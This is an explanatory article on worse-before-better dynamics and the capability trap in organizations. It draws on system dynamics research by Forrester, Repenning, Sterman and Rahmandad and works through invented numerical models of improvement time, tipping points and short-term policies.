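# Worse-before-better dynamics and the capability trap in organizations

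## The two patterns and where the idea came from

Many lasting improvements lower performance before they raise it, a pattern that researchers who study organizations call worse-before-better. For example, a machine makes nothing while mechanics service it, so that day's output drops. Over the following months, the machine breaks down less often and spoils fewer parts, and output rises above its original level. If a supervisor cancels the servicing, the pattern is reversed to better-before-worse. Output is higher at first because the machine keeps running during the hours it would have been serviced, but wear later causes a lasting loss of output.

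An invented example shows how one machine can produce both patterns. Suppose it makes 100 good parts an hour and runs 40 hours a week, for 4,000 parts. The supervisor starts stopping it for four hours of servicing each week, and output immediately falls to 3,600. Over the next eight weeks, the servicing steadily raises the yield to 120 good parts an hour, or 4,320 in a 36-hour week. Weekly output stays below its old level for the first month, so anyone judging the servicing then would call it a failure. Output passes the old level in the fifth week, but the shop does not make up all the lost parts until about the end of the ninth. Then a new supervisor drops the servicing. Output jumps to a record 4,800 parts in the first week, then slides to 4,000 as wear pulls the yield back down to 100 an hour. That is 320 fewer parts a week than the shop was making before the servicing stopped.

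In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) model output as the time people spend working multiplied by the capability of the process. Capability is the stock of skill, equipment condition and working methods that determines how much an hour of work yields. They simulated a hypothetical process twice from the same starting point. In one run they moved effort from improvement to production. Output rose at first, because capability did not fall straight away, but later sank below its starting level. In the other run they moved effort towards improvement, and output dipped before settling permanently higher. Both curves follow from the researchers' assumptions about how fast capability grows and decays, not from measurements.

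### Stocks, flows, delays and loops

The vocabulary comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling companies and societies that the MIT professor Jay Forrester and his colleagues began to develop in 1956. Its basic element is the stock, a quantity that builds up or drains over time, such as the water in a bath, the skill of a workforce or the unfixed defects on a factory floor. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills and drains. At any moment the stock equals what was there at the start, plus everything that has flowed in since, less everything that has flowed out:

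stock(t) = stock(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [inflow(s) − outflow(s)] ds

A stock therefore cannot change instantly. If a firm stops all training today, its people will be just as skilled tomorrow. The firm loses skill only as people forget, leave or meet new equipment. If it only cuts back on training, skill may even keep rising for a while, as long as people still learn faster than they forget.

*Getting Quality the Old-Fashioned Way* (Repenning and Sterman, 1997) describes a paint shop that shows why it matters which stock a manager works on. Some products left the shop with small scratches, and customers filed warranty claims. Repainting a scratched part removes one defect from the stock of defects. But the scratches came from workers' watches, jewellery and belt buckles, which belong to a separate stock that Repenning and Sterman call process problems. Each process problem keeps creating new defects. Gloves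 and aprons stopped the scratches, whereas repainting would have had to continue for as long as the shop made parts. The scratches had become defects because customers grew more particular about finish, not because the shop had become careless. Process problems build up in this way without anyone doing anything wrong, as machines wear, staff change and procedures go out of date.

A delay is the time between an action and its effect. People need time to find the root cause of a problem, then to test a remedy and put it in place. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for something fairly simple, such as machine yield in a job shop, and at several years or more for product development.

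A causal diagram joins these elements with arrows that run from cause to effect. A plus sign at the arrowhead means that the two move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A balancing loop works to close a gap between a goal and the actual state. In a factory that has fallen behind on its orders, a wider gap leads to more overtime (plus), overtime leads to more output (plus), and output narrows the gap (minus). A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in either direction. A full restaurant attracts passers-by, who make it fuller, and an empty one puts them off. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing.

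Such a diagram shows only the direction of each effect. Someone has to put numbers on the arrows and run the model to find out whether a dip will last a week or three years, and whether the later gain will outweigh it.

### From Forrester's essay to the factory

The general claim behind both patterns is older than the research on factories. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that the short-run and long-run effects of a policy usually conflict. The essay grew out of his October 1970 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He wrote that a policy that improves matters within five to ten years usually makes them worse after ten. He was more careful about the opposite case, writing that policies that bring long-run improvement "may initially depress the behavior of the system". He did not claim that an early loss is a sign of a later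 gain. Forrester's 1995 revision of the essay removed the spans of years and kept the rest of the claim.

He considered the conflict treacherous because short-run effects are much easier to see than long-run ones. People who repeatedly respond to the short-run effects can burden a system with so many delayed problems that even heroic emergency measures stop working.

Forrester's best-known example was the American inner city. From 1968 he worked with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, on a computer model of how industry, housing and people affect one another as a city ages. In the model, cheap housing draws in poor people until they outnumber the jobs, and the ageing buildings take up land that employers could have used. More cheap housing eases the pressure briefly, but then more people arrive, and living standards fall until the inflow stops. A later model of the whole world gave a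 starker case of better-before-worse. In one run Forrester halved the normal birth rate from 1970 and raised investment by a fifth. The quality of life rose for 30 years, and then a pollution crisis struck at about the same date as in a run without the lower birth rate.

Forrester deliberately built these models from statements about how the parts of a system affect one another rather than from statistical series. His claim that the conflict "usually" occurs therefore rests on his group's experience of modelling companies and cities. That experience is a good reason to look for the conflict in a given case, but it is weak evidence of how often real policies produce it. His time scale is also far longer than a factory's, since what he called the short run would cover several generations of a product.

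Repenning came to MIT as a doctoral student in 1991 and joined a group that did mostly mathematical research, such as developing algorithms for scheduling and inventory. In the MIT Sloan podcast interview *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*, he recalls that he and Sterman began to ask whether anyone used the tools researchers like them were creating. The answer was "maybe sometimes, but not always", and he has studied the reasons ever since.

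### Good methods that firms did not keep up

Their main example was Total Quality Management (TQM), a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects instead of catching bad products at the end of the line. American firms eagerly adopted it in the 1980s, spurred by the success of Japanese manufacturers. By the mid-1990s, many managers considered it a fad. In one survey that Repenning and Sterman cite, it fell from third among business tools in 1993 to fourteenth in 1999. Another study found well-developed programmes in fewer than 10 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue.

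This needs explaining because the methods seem to work. Studies by Easton and Jarrell and by Hendricks and Singhal found that firms with serious programmes or quality awards did better than comparable firms. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, since US companies spent over $100 billion on management consultants and training in 1997 alone. Firms also kept returning to the same ideas under new labels. Statistical process control, which tracks variation in a process to catch faults early, came back as part of "six sigma", and the quality circle came back as the "high-performance work team".

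The methods' effectiveness is less certain than the later papers suggest. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, call TQM's efficacy "undeniable", but five years earlier they had described a more mixed record. A 1990 US government study found that finalists for the Baldrige Award, the national prize for quality, did no better in sales growth or profitability than comparable firms. One winner, the Wallace pipe company, went bankrupt soon afterwards. The chip maker Analog Devices used TQM to double its effective production capacity in under three years, yet its profits and share price fell, it laid off many workers, and commitment to the programme collapsed. Also, a firm that stays with a demanding programme for years is probably better run than most to begin with, so its results cannot all be put down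 to the programme. These doubts weaken the puzzle but don't remove it, because firms still dropped methods that had at least a fair chance of helping them, often before they could have known whether the methods worked.

The same 1997 paper already uses the phrase "worse before better" for this kind of record. Hendricks and Singhal had found that large firms earned unusually low stock returns in the two years before they won a quality award, and Repenning and Sterman took this as some evidence of the pattern. The evidence is thin, because share prices move for many reasons and a firm in trouble may be more inclined to start a quality programme.

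By 2001 Repenning and Sterman had done more than a dozen case studies, in industries as different as telecommunications, chemicals and recreational products. They concluded that the failures came from what happened when people who were already short of time had to take on a new programme, and had little to do with the choice of method. They called the result the capability trap, a self-reinforcing state in which low capability leaves no time to rebuild capability. They wrote the 2001 article for managers and took its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. In 2002 they made the case to scholars in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, through a study of two programmes at a US carmaker. They did not claim to have discovered the trade-off between producing and improving, which earlier researchers and popular business books had described. They wanted to explain why people who know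 about the trade-off still invest too little in improvement.

Repenning and Donald Kieffer, a senior lecturer at MIT, published the current version of the argument for managers, *There's Got to Be a Better Way*, in August 2025. They argue that budgets and strategies assume a predictable world. When events depart from the plan, people spend their days working around it, and this firefighting crowds out lasting repairs. They advise managers to choose a small piece of an important problem, on which a team can make progress in 30 to 60 days, and to let the results persuade other people. This shortens the delay described above, so that the gain arrives before people lose patience. The support for this advice comes mostly from cases, such as the Broad Institute's genetics laboratory, which became one of the largest Covid testing sites in the United States within six months. Repenning told MIT Sloan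 that practice in solving small problems had prepared the laboratory for this, but conceded that he cannot test what would have happened without it. The advice is also harder to follow when a problem doesn't split into quick pieces, which may be the case for skills that take years to build.

### Two other traps with similar names

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a "competency trap", which is easy to confuse with the capability trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and gets better at it. It never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine. The risk is lower when the new procedure is much better than the old one, or when people learn it quickly.

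A reinforcing loop drives both traps, but people in a competency trap grow more skilled, while in a capability trap skill and equipment decay. The way out is similar, though, because performance gets worse before it gets better. For example, a fast typist who switches to a better keyboard will type slowly for weeks.

In development economics, the phrase "capability traps" refers to governments. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps*, use it for states whose ability to carry out policies is very limited and improves slowly or not at all. They estimate that countries such as Haiti and Liberia, at their recent pace, would need hundreds of years or more to reach Singapore's administrative capability. They stress two mechanisms. In "isomorphic mimicry", a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, such as a modern budget law, without their function,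 and donors reward it for the form. In "premature load bearing", reformers give a weak administration tasks it cannot handle, and the strain weakens it further. The three continued the argument in a book, *Building State Capability* (2017).

Mimicry has little to do with a shortage of time. A ministry can have idle staff and still learn nothing, because it receives money and approval whether or not it performs. Premature load bearing is much closer to what Repenning and Sterman described in factories, since in both cases excessive demands wear down the ability to meet them. *The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference paper, applies the MIT version directly to public services and proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the trap also operates in mass transit, foster care, schools, prisons and health care.

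## How the capability trap works

In their 2001 article, Repenning and Sterman explain the trap using their rule that output equals working time multiplied by capability. Increasing either by a fifth increases output by a fifth, but the gain from overtime ends when the overtime does, while the gain from capability applies to every later hour. Managers can change working time immediately, but capability is a stock and changes only slowly.

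The model also includes a target, set by senior managers, for how much a process should produce, and everyone compares actual output with it. In the firms Repenning and Sterman studied, output was rarely above the target, so there was nearly always a gap to close. New machines or extra staff might close it, but the people who run a line from day to day can seldom order either, so they have to get more hours out of people or more output from each hour.

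### The four loops

The Work Harder loop is a balancing loop that acts quickly by getting more hours from people. A gap leads managers to press for production, so people spend more time working, output rises and the gap shrinks. The pressure may be an order to work overtime, a stiffer penalty for missing the target, or a senior manager starting to review the figures every day.

In the Work Smarter loop, managers respond to the gap by giving people time for training, maintenance and experiments, so that they get more from each hour. Capability rises after a delay, output follows and the gap shrinks. This loop is also balancing, but its results come later and are less certain, since a team may look for the cause of a fault and not find it.

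A firm could run both loops at once if its people had idle hours, but they usually have few. When pressure rises, they first give up breaks and stay late. Once they have no more of their own time to give, they cut the time they spend on improvement. This creates the Reinvestment loop. Less improvement lowers capability, which reduces output and widens the gap. The wider gap increases the pressure to produce, which leaves still less time for improvement. The loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links (more output narrows the gap, and more pressure cuts improvement). It can also run the other way, with higher capability narrowing the gap and leaving more time to raise capability further.

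The last loop is Shortcuts. Moving an hour from improvement to production raises output at once and shrinks the gap. When the supervisor cancels a team meeting or postpones maintenance, the line makes more parts that afternoon. A software engineer who leaves her code undocumented finishes sooner, and the missing documentation slows her down only weeks later, when she comes back to fix the bugs.

Shortcuts and Reinvestment both start when someone takes an hour away from improvement. Shortcuts acts through working time, which changes immediately, while Reinvestment acts through capability, which changes later. Repenning and Sterman call the interval between the two changes a "grace period". During this period, a supervisor who cancels maintenance gets real relief from the extra working hours. If capability fell the same day, the extra hours would bring no relief and nobody would be tempted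 to cancel. By the time the relief has worn off, the gap is wider than before and the supervisor has a stronger reason to cancel maintenance again.

The Reinvestment loop works more easily as a vicious cycle than as a virtuous one. In *The Capability Trap*, Erik Landry and Sterman point out that working harder automatically takes time from improvement, whereas the time freed by higher capability goes back into improvement only if someone decides to put it there. A firm can instead use that time to cut staff or raise the target. They also warn against calling every downward spiral a capability trap. An electricity company that loses customers may raise its prices to cover its fixed costs and so lose more customers. That reinforcing loop is ruinous, but it isn't a capability trap because it doesn't involve a shortage of time for maintenance.

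### Defects and the problems behind them

The 2001 model treats capability as a single stock. In their 2002 paper, Repenning and Sterman open it up and show where the lost output goes:

net output = gross output − new defects + repaired defects

As in the paint shop, the process problems that cause new defects are a separate stock, and repairs leave it untouched.

In a hypothetical factory, a worn clamp spoils five parts a week, and each part takes an hour to repair. Replacing the clamp would take 20 hours but save five hours of repairs a week, so the factory would recover the time in four weeks. But those 20 hours would come out of production in the week of the replacement, and the parts already spoiled would still need repair. A supervisor with a target to meet by Friday will therefore repair the parts and leave the worn clamp in place.

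Repairs thus compete with improvement for the same hours, which gives the 2002 model two Reinvestment loops instead of one. In one loop, pressure to produce crowds out improvement. In the other, a growing pile of defects does so, because people who are repairing parts cannot be looking for causes. (The paper also renames Shortcuts "Focus on Throughput", but the loop works in the same way.)

Improvement work reduces output less when an organization has slack. If a machine stands idle on Sundays, mechanics can service it then without losing output, but if it runs around the clock, every hour of servicing is an hour of lost production. Repenning and Sterman expect the trap to be more likely where people and machines are more fully used, where improvement takes longer to show results, and where more other things change during that delay, making the results hard to trace.

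The stock of process problems also explains why people can cut improvement time for a while without any sign of harm. Suppose, in another invented case, that ten new problems appear in a plant each month and its staff remove 15, so the stock falls by five a month. A manager then cuts improvement time by a fifth. Staff now remove 12 problems a month, so the stock still falls by two. Quality keeps improving, and the cut seems harmless. The manager then cuts the remaining time by a quarter, staff remove nine problems a month, and the stock begins to grow. The second cut would have looked no different beforehand, but it turns the Reinvestment loops from virtuous to vicious, and the extra defects may take months to become noticeable.

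### One worker with 40 hours

The following invented example puts numbers on the arrows, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and not taken from any workplace.

A worker has 40 hours a week and spends h of them on improvement and the rest on production. Capability, C, is the number of units that an hour of production yields:

output per week = (40 − h) × C

dC/dt = (√(h/4) − C) / 20, with t in months

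The term √(h/4) is the level of capability that h hours a week can maintain. The square root gives diminishing returns, since the worker needs four times the hours to maintain twice the capability. The 20 means that capability adjusts slowly, taking 20 months after any change in h to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its new level.

With four hours of improvement a week, the worker can maintain a capability of 1 and makes 36 units. The table shows what happens if the worker switches permanently to eight hours or one hour.

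| Months after the change | Output with 8 hours of improvement | Output with 1 hour of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 36.3 |
| 6 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| 12 | 38.0 | 30.2 |
| 24 | 41.3 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 44.6 | 20.5 |
| In the long run | 45.3 | 19.5 |

With eight hours, output returns to 36 after about seven months. By then the worker has lost about 59 units, a little more than a week and a half of normal output, and doesn't make up the whole loss until about month 15. Either date could count as the point when the change proves worthwhile.

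With one hour, output falls below 36 after a little more than three months. The early gain is about 21 units, and the later shortfall cancels it before the end of the seventh month. After that, the worker's total output stays behind, and output keeps falling toward little more than half its old level.

Without the delay, neither pattern would occur. If capability moved to its new level at once, the change to eight hours would raise output straight from 36 to 45.3 and the change to one hour would lower it to 19.5, so the choice would be obvious.

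### When the target comes first

So far the worker has chosen the hours and accepted the resulting output. With fixed hours of improvement, capability always settles at √(h/4), whatever its starting value, and a bad month does no lasting harm. The trap can arise only if the worker tries to hold output at a target.

Suppose, then, that the worker must make 36 units every week, spends as many hours on production as that takes, and uses only the remainder for improvement. Production takes 36/C hours, so

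h = 40 − 36/C

and capability changes according to

dC/dt = (√(10 − 9/C) − C) / 20

C stays constant when C² = 10 − 9/C, or C³ − 10C + 9 = 0, which factors as (C − 1)(C² + C − 9) = 0. The positive solutions are C = 1 and C ≈ 2.54.

At C = 1 the worker spends 36 hours on production and four on improvement, as before, and could continue indefinitely if nothing disturbed the balance. But if capability drops by 5 per cent, for instance because a new machine is unfamiliar, producing 36 units takes 37.9 hours, which leaves 2.1 for improvement. That is enough to maintain a capability of only about 0.73, so capability falls further, production takes more hours and improvement gets fewer. After about two and a half months the worker spends all 40 hours on production. Output stays at 36 until then, so a manager who looked only at output would see nothing wrong. Afterwards, output halves about every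 14 months.

A 5 per cent gain has the opposite effect. At C = 1.05 the worker needs 34.3 hours for production and has 5.7 left for improvement, enough to maintain a capability of about 1.2. Capability climbs slowly towards 2.54, taking about two years to reach 1.5. Output stays at 36 throughout, so the gain appears only as fewer hours spent on production.

C = 1 is therefore a tipping point. The Reinvestment loop raises the stock above this level and lowers it below, because the worker has so few hours for improvement. A 1 per cent loss of capability adds 1 per cent, or about 0.36 hours, to the time production takes. This uses up 9 per cent of the four improvement hours, and with the hours that remain the worker can maintain nearly 5 per cent less capability than before, so the initial loss grows.

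Two other groups of simulations show the same pattern. Morrison's *Insights from Modeling the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2007) turns most of the 2002 diagram into equations but leaves out the repair of defects. Workers in the simulated plant have 4,000 hours a week between them and, like the invented worker, improve the process only in the hours left over from production. They make little if they spend too few hours on production, and mostly defective units if they spend too many. Morrison's figures imply that the plant can sustain at most about 1,300 good units a week, with a little over two thirds of the hours spent on production. If workers spent every hour on production, output would eventually fall to 400.

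The invented worker can sustain at most 48.7 units, with 13⅓ hours of improvement. Any lower output can come from two different ways of dividing the hours between production and improvement. The worker can make 36 units, for example, with four hours of improvement and a capability of 1, or with nearly 26 hours of improvement and a capability of 2.54. The two states have the same output but respond very differently to a higher target. Morrison gave the same target increase to two plants with equal output. The plant with few process problems met the new target and kept meeting it, though with somewhat more defects. The plant that had relied on long production hours improved briefly and then collapsed. A target above the best sustainable output made even the plant with few process problems collapse.

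In both plants, output first rose when the target was raised, so early results did not show which targets were safe. Even in the safe case, output settled at the new target about 14 weeks after the increase, but process problems kept growing long after that. Morrison gave the simulated workers full and immediate knowledge of output, defects and their own hours. Managers in real firms make matters worse by misjudging the causes of a shortfall, but the collapse in Morrison's model happens without that mistake.

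In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) simulated product development at a firm that launches one product a year. Its engineers divide their time between fixing the design that is about to launch and early work on the next one, such as finding out what customers need and whether a technology works. When time is short, they give priority to the product nearest launch. Skipping early work leads to design faults a year later.

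In this model, a firm that completes 60 per cent of the early work one year will complete about 75 per cent the next year and almost all of it the year after. A firm that completes 40 per cent will complete about 25 per cent the next year and will eventually do none. The tipping point lies somewhere between these two levels. When Repenning and colleagues raised the workload by 20 per cent for a single year, the firm recovered, but after a one-year increase of 25 per cent it never did, even though the workload had returned to normal.

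They also found that the more work a firm plans for its engineers in a normal year, the closer the tipping point moves to the firm's usual state, and the smaller the surprise that will push the firm over it. In the invented example, a target of 30 units instead of 36 would lower the tipping point from a capability of 1 to about 0.80, so the worker could lose up to a fifth of that capability and still recover.

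### Getting out

Once capability is below the tipping point, the worker can't rebuild it and meet the target in the same 40 hours. At C = 0.95, the worker needs 3.6 hours of improvement just to keep capability steady, which leaves time to produce only 34.6 units. Producing the target of 36 units leaves too little time for improvement, so capability falls. To raise capability, the worker has to produce fewer than 34.6 units for a time.

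The sacrifice is small if the manager makes it early. Suppose the manager lowers the target to 30 units when capability has slipped to 0.95. The worker now has more than eight hours for improvement, and capability passes 1 after about two months. If the manager keeps the lower target a little longer, until capability is clear of the tipping point, he or she can restore the old target without capability falling back below that point. If the manager waits until capability has halved, the worker can't make even 30 units. Setting aside eight hours for improvement would at first cut output to 16 units, and capability would take almost 16 months to return to 1.

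The conclusion depends on the working week being fixed at 40 hours. At C = 0.95, an hour and a half of overtime each week would hold capability steady without reducing output, and more would rebuild it. Overtime helps here only because it goes into improvement, whereas in the Work Harder loop it all goes into production. A firm could also hire someone. Either option uses money or people's evenings instead of reducing output, so performance still gets worse first if the manager counts the extra spending and hours.

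By the same logic, Repenning and colleagues warn that new development tools can harm an overloaded firm, even if they would help one with time to spare. Firms with too many late design faults often buy such tools, but engineers need time to learn them. The extra work may push the firm over the tipping point or further below it. Repenning and colleagues therefore advise managers to reduce the workload whenever they introduce a new tool.

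In their simulations, cancelling weak projects before detailed design began worked, and so did skipping a year's launch, because both reduce the amount of work. Postponing a troubled product is no substitute, because it keeps using engineers until it launches and then competes with the next product.

### What depends on the numbers

Some of these results would hold under almost any change in the numbers. Output must first move in the same direction as working time, because capability cannot change instantly. In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) found both worse-before-better and better-before-worse in a different model, in which a firm divides its effort between current revenue and capability. They needed to assume only that capability behaves as a stock and that the firm starts with, or moves to, too little investment in it.

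The last condition matters because a worker who already spends more than 13⅓ hours a week on improvement would gain immediately and permanently from a moderate cut in that time. The stock ensures an early change in output, but not a later reversal.

The dates in the example depend on the assumed 20 months. If capability took twice as long to respond, every date would double, but the levels of output and the tipping point would not change. Rahmandad and colleagues found the same in their model, provided that the disturbances lasted proportionally longer.

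The tipping point depends on how hard people defend the target. Rahmandad and colleagues varied how much of a revenue shortfall their simulated managers made up, from none to all of it. Below a certain strength of defence there was no tipping point, and the firm recovered from every temporary shock. Above it, a tipping point appeared and moved closer to the firm's normal state as the defence grew stronger. At one fairly strong setting, the firm survived a temporary 25 per cent fall in revenue but not one of 30 per cent. Habitually investing too little in capability also brought the tipping point closer, and if the underinvestment was severe enough, the healthy state disappeared and the firm declined without any shock.

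The hypothetical worker makes up every shortfall in full. If the worker made up less than about 22 per cent of each small shortfall, C = 1 would no longer be a tipping point, and capability would gradually return to it after a small loss. Because the worker starts exactly on the tipping point, a loss of any size would start a decline, not just the 5 per cent loss used here. A worker who had reached a capability of 2.54 could lose 60 per cent of it and still recover.

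The least believable part of the example is how high capability climbs. At a capability of 2.54, the worker would spend 14 hours a week producing and 26 improving. Few employers would allow that for long. Most would raise the target or cut the hours, and a target above 48.7 units would start a collapse from any level of capability.

The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it may seem. Morrison started from the 2002 diagram, and Repenning worked on the other two models, so all three share basic assumptions about stocks and scarce time. The models show that the trap follows from those assumptions, but they can't show how common it is or how much an hour of improvement work is worth in a given workplace.

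The value of that hour determines whether later gains make up for an early loss of output. In the example, the worker needs four times the hours to maintain twice the capability. Suppose improvement had a much weaker effect, so that doubling the hours raised capability by only 7 per cent in the long run instead of 41. Going from four hours to eight would still cut output from 36 to 32, but output would then recover only to 34.3, a permanent loss. After one month, the worker would be making 32.1 units a week if improvement was weak and 32.6 if it was strong.

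## Models in which favouring the short term is the better policy

Improvement work that would eventually make up for the output lost to it can still be a poor choice when the time horizon is short. The hypothetical worker who goes from four hours of improvement a week to eight needs about 15 months to make up the lost output. If the firm plans to drop the product after a year, the worker will have produced about nine fewer units than by staying at four hours, so a manager would be right to refuse the extra hours.

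Perhaps, then, many firms that neglect capability are not making a mistake. The fullest argument for this view comes from Hazhir Rahmandad, whom Repenning and Sterman mentored. In *Connecting Strategy and System Dynamics* (2015), he traces the argument to a conversation with a friend who was building a software company. Rahmandad urged him to give the product a sound architecture and invest in testing tools. The friend agreed that both were worth having, but investors would judge him on early results, and without those he would have no money to invest in anything. A late launch would also give a rival the market.

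### A capability that builds another capability

Rahmandad, in *Why myopic policies persist?*, a 2007 conference paper, divides a firm's capability into two stocks. Operational capability earns money directly, as a production line does. Dynamic capability, such as skill in designing new products, earns nothing itself but makes each dollar spent on operational capability go further. Each month the firm spends R on the two together and puts a share f of it into dynamic capability:

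profit = p·O − R − c

dO/dt = (1 − f)·R·max(a, g(D)) − O/m

dD/dt = f·R·e − D/n

O and D are the stocks of operational and dynamic capability, and m and n are their average lives in months. Each unit of O earns p a month, c is the firm's other costs, and each dollar spent on dynamic capability builds e units of it. The function g(D) is the efficiency of operational investment, which rises with D, but by less and less.

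The letter a stands for the efficiency of ad hoc problem solving, which means dealing with each need as it arises. For example, a firm without designers can buy a start-up that already has a product. The firm uses whichever route is more efficient, so its efficiency never falls below a.

If f stays constant, both stocks settle and profit becomes

p·m·(1 − f)·R·max(a, g(f·R·e·n)) − R − c

In Rahmandad's example the firm spends $1 million a month on capabilities and $2 million on everything else, and both capabilities last ten months on average. His equations then give these long-run profits:

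| Share spent on dynamic capability | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| 0% | $750,000 |
| 4% | $600,000 |
| 8% | $450,000 |
| 10% | $730,000 |
| 15% | $1,143,000 |
| 24% | $1,348,000 |
| 35% | $1,160,000 |
| 50% | $521,000 |

Profit has one peak when the firm allocates nothing to design and a higher one when it allocates 24 per cent. Up to about 8 per cent, the firm wastes money on a design department that is still less efficient than buying products in. Above that level the department is more efficient, and profit rises until design takes too much money from production.

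A manager who starts at zero and raises the share in steps of one percentage point will see profit fall at each of the first eight steps, even after waiting for each step's full effect, and may well give up before profit starts to rise. Waiting longer at a low share doesn't help, although it would in an ordinary worse-before-better dip. The firm has to raise the share above 10 per cent to earn more than it did by spending nothing. *If Higher Pay Is Profitable, Why Is It So Rare?* describes a similar landscape in mass-market services, with one profit peak at low pay and simple tasks and another at high pay and varied tasks.

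### When a capability is worth building

The peak at 24 per cent is the higher one only if dynamic capability lasts long enough. With Rahmandad's other figures unchanged, it must last more than about 6.4 months, or the firm does best to spend nothing on it. The result depends on the product of budget, building efficiency and life (R·e·n), so a firm with half the budget needs a life of nearly 13 months. A small firm may therefore be right to buy in what a large one develops itself. Spending nothing would also be the better policy, even with a ten-month life, if ad hoc problem solving were 16 per cent more efficient.

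These conditions define a capability frontier, which separates capabilities worth building from those that aren't. The frontier leads Rahmandad to hypothesize that firms in fast-changing markets may need less dynamic capability, because it becomes obsolete sooner there. This contradicts much of the research on strategy, in which many scholars recommend dynamic capability for such markets.

In these equations, capability that erodes slowly also takes a long time to reach a new level, which is a drawback for anyone who values money now above money later. In the simulations of earnings pressure by Rahmandad and colleagues, a firm that ignores interest does best by putting half its effort into capability. Their formula implies that at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the best share falls to 48 per cent if capability lasts one year and to 40 per cent if it lasts five. Ordinary interest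 rates therefore justify putting somewhat less effort into capability, but nothing close to abandoning it.

### When profit pays for the next investment

So far the firm has had $1 million a month to invest, regardless of its earnings. That may suit a maintenance department with a set budget, but not the software founder. Rahmandad therefore made the budget, R, a fixed fraction of the revenue left after other costs. The best share for dynamic capability then fell from 24 to 9 per cent.

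Spending on operational capability compounds sooner than spending on dynamic capability. A dollar spent on operational capability soon raises sales, and part of the extra revenue goes into the budget for the next round of investment. A dollar spent on dynamic capability must first make later investment more efficient, so it completes fewer rounds in the same time. In one set of simulations, the firm that spent nothing on dynamic capability grew fastest for the first eight months. A firm that spent 10 per cent on it took the lead about two months later.

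Growth also removes the peak at zero investment. A small share of a growing budget eventually pays for a design department good enough to beat ad hoc problem solving, so in the long run some investment is better than none.

Rahmandad found no worse-before-better paths in this version of the model. Any fall in output reduced the next budget, which weakened both capabilities and reduced output again, and the firm never recovered. Managers could accept slower growth to build dynamic capability, but not a fall in output. Rahmandad expected the usual dip and recovery to return when the link between profit and budget is weaker.

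The size of the shift depends on how closely the budget follows profit. In his 2015 account, the best share falls from 24 per cent with a fixed budget to about 7 per cent when the budget comes almost entirely from earnings. Delays in reinvesting profit and diminishing returns to size make the shift smaller but do not reverse it.

The simulated growth is extremely fast, however. Once fixed costs are small relative to sales, even the firm that never invests in dynamic capability grows by more than 10 per cent a month, which at least triples its sales every year. A start-up might grow that fast for a while, but a car plant or a chemical works can't, so the growth argument is a weak justification for favouring the short term in the kind of firm where Repenning and Sterman found the trap.

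### When rivals take the customers

Rahmandad next placed many such firms in a market of fixed size. When their combined capacity exceeds demand, sales go to each firm in proportion to its capacity. Any firm that lets its capacity fall loses customers, and the money they bring for future investment, to its rivals.

He first ran 101 firms, each spending a different whole percentage, from 0 to 100, on dynamic capability. After five months the firm that spent nothing on it was selling the most. After about 40 months the firm at 9 per cent had overtaken it, and in longer runs that firm drove out all the others. It could make up for its slower start by taking customers from the many badly run firms in the market.

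A different firm won when the competition was stronger. In a market of six firms that spent 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 per cent on dynamic capability, the firm that spent 3 per cent won, but it took more than 40 months to overtake the firm that spent nothing. With only two firms, the one that spent less always won.

These firms kept to their policies whatever their rivals did, but managers who think about their rivals have a further reason to cut investment. Firms that invest more than most lose customers at the start, so nobody wants to be in the upper half. If every firm chooses 9 per cent or less, anyone above the middle of that range loses, and the others move down. The same reasoning then applies to the lower range. Rahmandad compares this to a game in which players choose numbers and whoever comes closest to a third of the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by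 changing its policy alone, is zero.

The 2007 paper reached that result by analogy. Rahmandad later searched for the equilibrium numerically and found that it was at zero in many of the settings he tried, though his method can't show that no other equilibrium exists. The pressure to favour the short term is weaker when firms have room to grow. When four firms spending 0, 5, 10 and 15 per cent started in a large market, the one at 10 per cent eventually led, but in a saturated market the one at zero won. The journal version, *Impact of Growth Opportunities and Competition on Firm-Level Capability Development Trade-offs* (Rahmandad, 2012), concludes that a short-term focus can persist without impatience, bad incentives, biased judgement or any failure to learn.

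Rahmandad's result depends heavily on the assumption that each simulated firm chooses its share once and keeps it. A fully rational manager would vary the share, as he acknowledges, perhaps by chasing sales first and investing once the firm has customers and cash. He also suggests that a firm with a large cash reserve can invest through a dip, and that a young market gives firms time to build dynamic capability before the fight for customers begins. His result therefore justifies neglect only during a particular period of a firm's life.

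### Sound for the firm, costly for others

Rahmandad's model doesn't establish that firms all end up worse off when each follows the policy that is best for itself, though this can happen. If identical firms share a fixed market equally, each sells the same amount whichever policy they all adopt, as long as it lets them meet demand, so they lose nothing by all choosing zero. Customers might lose through worse products or higher prices, but the model includes neither.

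In other models, short-termism does leave firms collectively worse off. In *The short-termism trap* (Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, 2024), firms choose shorter projects to attract well-informed investors who don't want to wait. Trading by these investors makes the share price a better guide to managers' performance, which helps a firm reward its managers. But the supply of informed money is limited, so when every firm shortens its projects, none attracts more of it than before, and they all lose the extra value of longer projects.

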